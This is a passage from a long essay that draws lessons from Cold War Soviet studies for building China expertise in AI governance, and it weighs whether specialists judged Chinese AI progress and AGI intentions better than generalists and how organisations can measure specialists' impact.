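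A few specialists did study the other republics, but they didn't do much better at prediction. In the late 1970s the French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse suggested that the Soviet Union might split along the borders of its republics. She expected the pressure to come from the growing Muslim population of Central Asia, but no separatist movements emerged there, and its governments wanted to keep the union. Her forecast gave no role to Ukraine, whose vote for independence in December 1991 left the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, with little choice but to dissolve the Soviet state. More experts on Ukraine might have helped, but Carrère d'Encausse saw where the country might split and was still wrong about the cause.

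### The break with Washington

Soviet studies began to lose funding in the late 1960s, long before the Soviet Union collapsed. Around 1967 the Ford Foundation shifted money from international studies at American universities to universities abroad, and to urban and African-American studies at home. Its grants for international studies fell from $48 million to $6 million in two years. The federal programmes shrank as well. The Nixon administration tried to abolish Title VI, which survived only because universities lobbied for it and Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, intervened.

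Scholars' relations with the government broke down at about the same time. Mosely's generation had served in the war and saw no conflict in teaching students one day and advising the CIA the next. In thousands of documents, Engerman found no scholar of that generation who objected in principle to government work. Many younger scholars did object, especially after the Vietnam War. Student protesters who occupied university buildings found papers revealing secret links between their professors and the government.

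The historian Ronald Suny, who was an exchange student in the Soviet Union in 1965–66, remembers his generation as broadly progressive and in favour of détente. Students and young lecturers resented the State Department's part in running the exchanges and how closely the organisers supervised their private lives. Mosely did not understand how attitudes had changed. In 1967, with campuses in turmoil, he published an essay that praised scholars for their influence on affairs of state.

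Soviet studies declined partly because of politics, but also because universities increasingly rewarded scholars for work that impressed other political scientists or economists, whatever country it was about. A young specialist on Soviet politics might get more credit for an article on voting theory than for a briefing on the Politburo. Other scholars moved to think tanks and became policy commentators who relied less and less on academic research. China specialists at AI governance organisations run some risk of neglecting serious research on China for similar reasons, because an AI journal may not value knowledge of Chinese institutions, and a quick comment for the press takes less work than a long study.

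In the 1970s a group of scholars found a partial remedy by persuading the Defense Department to pay for a National Council for Soviet and East European Research. Academics alone chose the projects, though recipients had to submit reports that went to government agencies. Even so, one scholar with long experience of government work wanted the grants to be generous, to make up for the "psychic cost" of taking military money. The council funded research on literature as well as politics and outlasted the Soviet Union, but it did not bring the two sides of the field back together.

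### Did government money distort the research?

Engerman began his book expecting to find that government money had harmed Soviet studies, assuming, for example, that Harvard's work for the Air Force would be about bombing targets. He concluded instead that the field did its best work while government money was flowing, because officials in the early 1950s were willing to let scholars do scholarly work. He blames later problems on agencies that demanded immediate relevance, and on academics who cared more about their disciplines than about the region.

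Some people who worked in the field remember it less fondly. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, Alexander Cooley and George Gavrilis draw on 26 interviews with people connected to Columbia's institute. The historian Loren Graham thought that his colleagues may have been less able to question American policy because they were both intellectuals and policy advisers. Others recalled that some students learned to see émigrés as "devious" and avoid them. Cooley, a political scientist, warned against romanticising a period when the field excluded women and distrusted émigrés. He and Gavrilis also argue that after 1991 the field's people spread into human rights work, business and the study of the new states, and that the field did not collapse. Cooley directed the institute, so he had an interest in showing that it still mattered.

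The Harvard project supports both sides. It did not reach the conclusion the Air Force might have wanted, which is good evidence against the cruder suspicions about its sponsorship. But Air Force money helped spread the idea that the Soviet Union was a stable industrial society, which influenced how a generation of scholars thought about Soviet politics. The idea was a useful argument against a reckless war in 1953, but by 1985 it may have made collapse harder to imagine. The researchers seem to have reached it honestly, so a declaration of independence from the sponsor would not have prevented the later mistake, though rival studies with other assumptions might have.

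Political scientists took up the same question in a journal symposium on Engerman's book. The editor asked the contributors, including Hanson (2010, *Soviet Studies, National Security and the Production of “Useful” Knowledge*), what the history implied for new security programmes such as Minerva, which the Pentagon had set up to fund social science. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, had cited Cold War "Kremlinology" as its model. Engerman thought Gates had drawn the wrong lesson, because Minerva paid a few senior scholars to work on subjects that Pentagon officials chose, whereas the founders of Soviet studies had spent much of their money on language training, libraries and graduate students.

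A foundation that wants more expertise on Chinese AI faces the same choice. It can commission a report on this year's regulations and have it in a few months, or it can fund work whose results it cannot predict, such as a doctorate or a translation series. The Soviet case favours spending some money on the second kind of grant and letting people outside the foundation choose the topics. It does not show how much to spend, because nobody tested the two approaches against each other.

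### Title VI since then

Title VI continued after the emergency that led to its creation, and became part of the Higher Education Act in 1980. By 2005, about three-fifths of its money went to university centres and to fellowships in languages and area studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Interest in the programmes had grown again because of terrorism.

Evaluating the programmes is hard, partly because Congress kept changing their aims. The legislative history appended to the National Academies' 2007 review shows that lawmakers added economic competitiveness, the training of minorities and work with schools to the original aims. *International Education*, a page from NAICU, an association of private colleges, also lists help for businesses that operate abroad. A centre could do well at one of these and badly at another. Congress also dropped the rule that people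 who took the fellowships should be available for teaching or public service. In 1958, one congressman had already pointed out that nothing in the bill could make anyone who learned a language go to Lebanon afterwards.

Title VI has not been enough to give the government the language speakers it needs. During the 1958 debate, another congressman was shocked that only five American diplomats in Arabic-speaking countries were fluent in Arabic. Before the attacks of September 2001, the FBI still had so few proficient Arabic translators that it fell badly behind on surveillance recordings. In 2016, nearly a quarter of the State Department's overseas posts with a language requirement were held by people who did not meet it. The shortages might have been worse without Title VI, so these figures do not show that the money was wasted. To find out, someone would have to follow fellowship holders for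 years and compare their careers with those of similar applicants who narrowly missed out.

The programmes are now much weaker, after the Education Department cuts that Levine and Doshi described. Even before those cuts, enrolments in Russian had fallen almost to their 1958 level, although far more people now go to college.

### How far the comparison goes

Engerman thinks the conditions that produced Soviet studies probably can't be repeated. During the Second World War, hundreds of scholars had gone into government and met the people who ran the foundations. Universities were expanding, so graduates could expect academic jobs. The public accepted close ties between professors and intelligence agencies. A Western university or safety non-profit would now have to defend such ties.

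The sums were also far beyond what AI governance organisations have. At 2008 prices, the Harvard interview project alone cost about as much as five years of stipends and research funds for 38 of the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellows, and the institute has only five such fellows. A single organisation could still afford its own version of some of the cheaper work, such as a shared index of Chinese AI documents or a small fund that lets outside scholars choose which projects to support.

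Time is harder to find than money. Mosely started his Russian course in 1941, and Fainsod's book on Smolensk appeared 17 years later. The Cold War lasted long enough for such slow work to be useful. An organisation that wants to influence the current US–China talks on AI may have only a year or two.

In other ways, China specialists have an easier start than Soviet specialists did. Universities have taught and studied modern China for decades, whereas Soviet studies barely existed as a field in 1946. Chinese regulators also publish many of their rules online, while the Joint Committee had to argue with postal inspectors over copies of *Pravda*.

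## Does China expertise improve judgements and decisions?

Sceptics have reasons to doubt that training specialists, paying good advisers and reading every translation would change an organisation's decisions. China specialists often disagree, as Sheehan and China Media Project do about what *anquan* covers, and a director can then follow whichever one gives the more convenient answer. Specialists also make mistakes, and even when they are right, people in power may ignore them, as they ignored the American economists who saw Soviet growth slowing.

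Academics have also misjudged China. The political scientist Amy Zegart asked "Why have so many been so off about China for so long?" in a 2019 essay for The Atlantic, quoted in the John Locke Foundation's *Learning from Misjudgments of China* (2019). Part of Zegart's answer was that policymakers and academics look for patterns across countries, while China has always been an exception. But that is a better argument against relying on generalists than against relying on China specialists, who spend their careers studying China.

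If the sceptics are right, specialists' judgements about Chinese AI should have been no more accurate than those of people without China expertise. Both groups have taken public positions on how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones, and on whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

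### How far behind were the Chinese models?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China move ahead. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said the United States was in "a relatively precarious position". Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that such fears were overblown. They wrote that China's language models trailed their international competitors by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the gap with the best American models was at least two or three years.

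Some of their evidence came from knowing the Chinese developers. Forbes had been impressed that WuDao 2.0, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters (the numbers that determine how a model processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3. Toner and colleagues pointed out that WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Of the Chinese models they had analysed, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese chips. A Chinese chief executive had joked to Xiao that China's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A careful generalist could have noticed that the parameter count was inflated, but would probably not have heard the chief executive's joke.

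Toner and colleagues probably overstated the gap. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so if Chinese developers were two years behind, none of them should have matched it before March 2025. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI strategy, name two earlier models that matched the best Western ones: Zhipu's GLM-4, from early 2024, and DeepSeek's V3, from late 2024. Counting from GPT-4, the first implies a lag of less than a year and the second a lag of about 21 months. People could dispute whether GLM-4 was as good as GPT-4, but 21 months is an upper limit, because the American models that V3 matched were better than GPT-4. Toner and colleagues did allow that Chinese developers might "turn a corner", but gave readers little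 idea of how soon.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, estimates from benchmark scores that by early December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap may be longer.

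Other parts of the 2023 article have proved more accurate. It said China was unlikely to surge ahead in AI, and China has not. It compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of faster American ones, and US officials still complain that Chinese companies copy American models. Its main advice was that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind China. That advice is untested, because Congress did not pass the rules the three had in mind.

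Ding had made the same kind of argument before, as *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported, and the release of ChatGPT three years later suggests that he was right. In September 2023, he told a Senate committee that China was far from being a science and technology superpower (Ding, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, 2023). He was judging China by how well it spreads new technology through its economy. Benchmark scores do not measure this, so the narrower gap between models does not refute him.

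Generalists made mistakes in both directions. China Leadership Monitor criticises the political scientist Graham Allison and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt for a report that overrated China's challenge to American leadership. But in 2023 Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. The independent writer Gwern Branwen came closer in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, where he guessed in 2024 that the United States would reach AGI a year before China, or two at the most. This guess is hard to compare with the article by Toner and colleagues because it was about a future technology and was made a year later.

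The record is not enough to tell whether the specialists or the executives judged better, because nobody asked both groups the same question on the same date. The result depends on whose quotations one collects. Specialists corrected an exaggeration in 2019, but some of them seem to have underrated Chinese models in 2023. The executives who warned of a close race look more accurate now, but they had a motive to give that warning however large the gap was, because they would have gained from lighter regulation.

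### Is China racing to build general AI?

Knowledge of Chinese politics should help more with questions about China's intentions. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, presents a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic about whether China is racing to beat the United States to AGI.

The Believer cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who has said his company is aiming for AGI, and the Bank of China's pledge to put 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) into AI over five years. The Skeptic replies that the pledge comes to $28 billion a year, spread across robotics, new materials and much else, while Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing for AGI. Alibaba plans to spend about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. When China's industry ministry funded work on AGI, it asked for data centres with just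 1,024 chips and put AGI in the same programme as the metaverse.

Anyone could do these sums, but the Skeptic's reading of a party statement took more knowledge of China. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Skeptic knew that party newspapers usually explain such announcements later, and found an article published in the People's Daily a couple of months afterwards. It described systems that can do many tasks, with no suggestion that they would outthink people. A generalist with a good translation of the Politburo statement would have had no reason to look for the article.

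ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It said this verdict could change if the government or major investors started to centralise resources radically and changed their tone in public. The debate covered only what China wanted, not whether it could succeed.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and competing with one another. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh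 and Loke add that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was near. China's leaders had not made it a national target, and focused on getting firms to adopt AI.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces the American side of the story. It reports that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Given the co-authorship, the article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, but it also quotes several China specialists who dispute the race story, including Matt Sheehan and Graham Webster of Stanford. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that AGI was not the goal of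 Chinese policymakers. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he makes exceptions for some company leaders, such as Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu.

There seems to be no direct reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, but some specialists have become less sure that China is not racing. China's new Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Two people who had both studied the subject drew different conclusions from this clause. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, notes that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models, so the phrase can no longer be explained as just meaning general-purpose AI. Transformer treats the word "explore" as a sign of caution.

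Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious", which suggests interest in AGI but not a race to build it. More worryingly, she argues that Western analysts look for the wrong terms. In the United States, people who expect AGI soon often talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Many Chinese scientists think instead that general intelligence will need robots that learn from the physical world. But a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and the developer MiniMax said that AI wrote 80 per cent of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, so an analyst who searched Chinese documents for that phrase would have missed both.

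Graylin and colleagues found in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories regard AGI as one long-term goal among several and define it as AI "smart enough to do human work". They also reported that the Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek. The stake could be an early case of the centralisation that ChinaTalk said would matter, or an ordinary rescue of a company with no conventional business model. Earlier in the year, Transformer had found no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, so by ChinaTalk's test the evidence still favoured the Skeptic.

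China specialists gave better-supported answers about whether China is racing than the executives and politicians who treated it as fact. But some non-specialists also questioned the claim. Gwern wrote in 2024 that only one side was racing, and Rendall and colleagues find it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues cite ChinaTalk among their sources, and they seem to have done well partly because they read specialists.

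Correct information about China could still mislead people who asked the wrong question. Chinese companies closed most of the gap with the leading AI models without a national AGI project. Someone who heard in early 2025 that China was not racing to AGI might have wrongly assumed that its models would stay far behind.

### How the AI safety community examined its own errors

The 2025 post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects failed predictions about China. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety. Besides Leahy's remark, it quotes a user who said China had neither the resources to compete over AGI nor any interest in doing so. The post accuses the community of underestimating China and then failing to admit it.

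Some of the people quoted in the post replied. Leahy said he had been describing 2023, when only Americans were stoking a race, and compared his critic to someone who faults a remark from 2006 because a recession began in 2008. But statements about risk are also about the future, so an accurate description of 2023 would not be a full defence. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the post had quoted him incompletely. He had written that a particular report contained no evidence that China was racing, and had not ruled out that it was. Another user thought the main predictions had been sound, because China still lacked computing power and the party still valued stability.

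The person who wrote the post then overcorrected, telling the others that the party had now been shown not to prioritise censorship. Anyone who knew China's standard for generative AI, with its rules on "core socialist values", could have pointed out the mistake.

When asked what would prove him wrong, Lovely suggested that a government was racing if it consolidated large amounts of computing power in projects it owned or funded. The critic rejected this test, believing that China had caught up without such projects. They disagreed about what "racing" meant, so evidence about China could not have settled the argument.

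An earlier dispute, in spring 2023, concerned the CAC's draft rules for generative AI. Some people in AI safety hoped the rules showed that Beijing would accept a treaty to limit AI. A forum user writing from China replied that this hope came from ignorance of how Beijing works. The rules were domestic regulation and did not signal openness to a treaty, just as regulating nuclear power stations is not an offer to disarm.

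Others asked for Chinese sources, since the user had given none. One argued that Beijing's motives might not matter, because Beijing might accept limits on both countries if it thought powerful models threatened stability wherever companies built them. The user answered that China wanted to win and that a tie would be a loss.

The final rules were softer than the draft, which fits the user's reading. It is impossible to say whether Beijing would have signed a treaty, because nobody offered it one. The user was less accurate about Chinese science, claiming that only one group in the country did technical work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) and that on current trends there would still be no field in five years. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had counted 24 key research groups in frontier AI safety. That category is broader than alignment, but a field had clearly appeared.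 Living in China may have helped the user interpret a government document, but it did not help them predict what Chinese scientists would do.

### Why knowledge fails to travel

Information about China can change a good deal as it passes from a traveller to a policy reader. After visiting Beijing in 2024, the physicist Stephen Hsu said on his podcast that people there had "quiet confidence" that China would complete its AI training despite American chip controls. Gwern passed on Hsu's impressions to a wider audience. A commenter on *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* checked the transcript and called the retelling "somewhat lossy". Readers who saw only Gwern's version could hardly have noticed what was missing.

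Management scholars have studied similar losses inside companies. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) argued that a company's own research produces inventions and also helps the company learn from other people's. If so, we would expect companies to do more research of their own where outside knowledge is harder to use. The paper tested this with a survey of research managers and federal data on sales and research spending, covering more than a thousand business units in American manufacturing. Broadly, companies spent more on research where the useful outside knowledge came from basic science, which takes more work to apply, than where it came from applied science.

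Cohen and Levinthal inferred absorptive capacity from spending and did not observe anyone learning. They also argue that one well-informed person can explain outside developments to colleagues, but that this works badly when the subject is difficult and changes fast. The company then needs several people who can deal with the outside world directly. Chinese AI policy is difficult and changes fast, so their argument suggests that an organisation needs more than one China specialist.

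Gabriel Szulanski looked at transfers themselves in *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996). He studied 122 attempts to copy 38 successful practices from one part of a company to another, in eight companies. For each attempt he sent questionnaires to the people who supplied the practice, the people who received it and a third party, and got 271 back. Managers often blame failed transfers on staff who don't want to share or to learn. Szulanski found that other obstacles mattered more:

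- The recipients lacked absorptive capacity.
- Nobody was sure why the practice worked, which he called causal ambiguity.
- The two sides had a distant or difficult relationship.

The same people rated both the obstacles and how badly the transfer had gone, so someone annoyed by a failure may have rated the obstacles as worse too. Copying a company routine is also different from judging a foreign government. But all three obstacles are easy to recognise in a think tank. Colleagues who don't know what TC260 is can't make much use of a warning about it. A specialist may be right that one official's speech matters more than another's without being able to explain why. And if colleagues hear from the specialist only when their drafts have problems, they will probably start avoiding those conversations. If Szulanski is right, having staff work with the specialist regularly will do more good than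 telling them to value China expertise more.

### Expertise without authority

A colleague can understand a specialist's advice and still have no power to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the planned US–China talks, calls this the "expertise-authority gap", though it applies the term to governments and AI model testing rather than to China specialists. In both countries, the officials who know most about testing often cannot make decisions, and those who can often cannot judge the tests.

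In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models from the leading American companies under voluntary agreements but cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its test results while they implemented a new executive order. China's foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks, but it lacks technical staff and the rank to direct the agencies that run AI policy.

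Asia Society says the 2024 Geneva talks did not continue because both sides had mostly sent diplomats and security officials with little technical capacity. The change of US president explains this at least as well, since the new administration could have dropped the talks even if both countries had sent their best engineers.

People with expertise can also gain authority by taking government jobs. Transformer describes how several people connected with CSET moved into the Biden White House and worked on the 2022 controls on chip exports to China. CSET has many China specialists, but the administration came to act on the belief that there is a race to AGI, which Sheehan, Chan and others reject. The specialists who disagreed could publish their views, but they were not making the decisions. Paul Triolo complained in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that policymakers and most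 think tanks had adopted a zero-sum view of the competition.

A small organisation faces a similar problem when a junior China specialist advises a director who has already promised a funder a particular argument. The organisation could let the specialist hold back a paper until the director has answered an objection in writing. An outright veto would be unwise, because a specialist who believed in 2023 that Chinese models were years behind might have blocked a paper that turned out to be right.

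### One claim, from outline to press release

Suppose a think tank is planning a paper on whether the United States should require companies to submit their models for testing before release. The outline includes the sentence "China is racing to build AGI, so any delay would hand it the lead."

A specialist who sees the outline can split this into three claims that need different evidence: that the Chinese government has made AGI a national goal, that Chinese companies are trying to build it, and that a delay of a certain length would let them overtake. The researchers can then have one person read the Five-Year Plan and another estimate how far behind Chinese models are. If the specialist sees only the finished draft, the writers will be tempted to add "reportedly" instead of doing this research.

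During the research, somebody finds the plan's promise to explore paths to AGI and takes it as proof. The specialist can point out that, as Qian notes, the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and can ask whether "China" here means the government or private companies. The draft might now read: "China's government says it will explore paths to AGI, and some Chinese companies openly pursue it, but there is no sign of a single national project."

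Then an editor with 200 words for the summary shortens this to "China is pursuing AGI", and the press office changes "pursuing" to "racing towards". Something similar may have happened in 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In his reply to the LessWrong post, Lovely said that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. He added that far more people would read the 300-word Reuters story. To prevent this, a specialist would have needed to see what the commission told the press as well as the report.

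The paper's recommendation may not change even if it adopts all of the specialist's changes to the wording. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain powerful models before release. If the American lead is about three months, a compulsory 30-day delay could reduce it by a third, though companies would keep training new models in the meantime. Whether Beijing has a plan for AGI makes little difference to this calculation. The specialist would have made the paper more accurate, but the director's decision should depend more on a technical estimate of the American lead.

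### Measuring whether specialists make a difference

An organisation can find out fairly cheaply whether its specialists change anything, as long as it starts keeping records before it knows the answers.

An organisation could test whether early review by a China specialist helps by tossing a coin for each paper that mentions China. If the coin lands heads, the specialist sees the outline as well as the full draft, and if it lands tails, only the full draft. Someone then counts how many claims about China changed and checks whether any recommendation did. The count should separate changes of substance from changes of wording, or specialists who want to look useful will rewrite sentences to raise it. An outside reader who doesn't know the result of the toss could also look for remaining mistakes. Ten papers in each group would be too few to detect a small benefit, but enough to notice if early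 review hardly ever changed a recommendation.

Pairing a China specialist with an AI researcher as co-authors should help with the distant relationships that Szulanski described. Before starting each paper, both could privately write down their answer to its main question and how likely they think it is to be right. If the finished papers nearly always match the AI researcher's first answer, the specialist is probably there to add credibility. To test whether the AI researcher has learned from the specialist, the organisation could give the researcher a new Chinese document six months later and ask who issued it, whether it is binding and what it changes. A colleague who has never worked with a China specialist would answer the same questions for comparison.

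Forecasts allow a direct comparison of specialists and generalists, which the public record lacks. Both groups would give probabilities on the same day for the same questions, such as whether a Chinese model will lead a named benchmark by June. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while one who gives 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

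Suppose the specialist says 70 per cent on every question and is right to do so, because 70 per cent of the events happen:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

The specialist's average lead over someone who always says 50 per cent is then 0.04. Luck could easily hide a lead that small. If the questions are independent, the expected lead reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, after about 84 questions. An organisation asking 30 questions a year would need almost three years, so several organisations would do better to share one set of questions.

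A correction log is a list of an organisation's published claims about China, with the evidence that would overturn each one. If Toner and colleagues had kept one in 2023, an entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The best Chinese language models are at least two years behind the best American ones |
| Date | Mid-2023 |
| What would overturn it | A Chinese model matches GPT-4 before March 2025 |
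| Result | Overturned by the end of 2024, when DeepSeek released V3 |
| Action | Tell readers, and check later papers that repeat the claim |

The useful measures of how well an organisation corrects its mistakes are how many days it takes to correct a claim after contrary evidence appears, and how many later papers repeat the claim in the meantime. The number of corrections alone is a poor measure, because an organisation that never looks for its mistakes will record none.

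Before an important decision, the director can also write down a provisional choice, hear the specialist's advice, and then record the final choice. If the choice never changes over twenty decisions, the director may have been right each time or may have ignored the advice. The forecast scores would help show which, because a director who forecasts events in China as well as the specialist does has less reason to change the decision.
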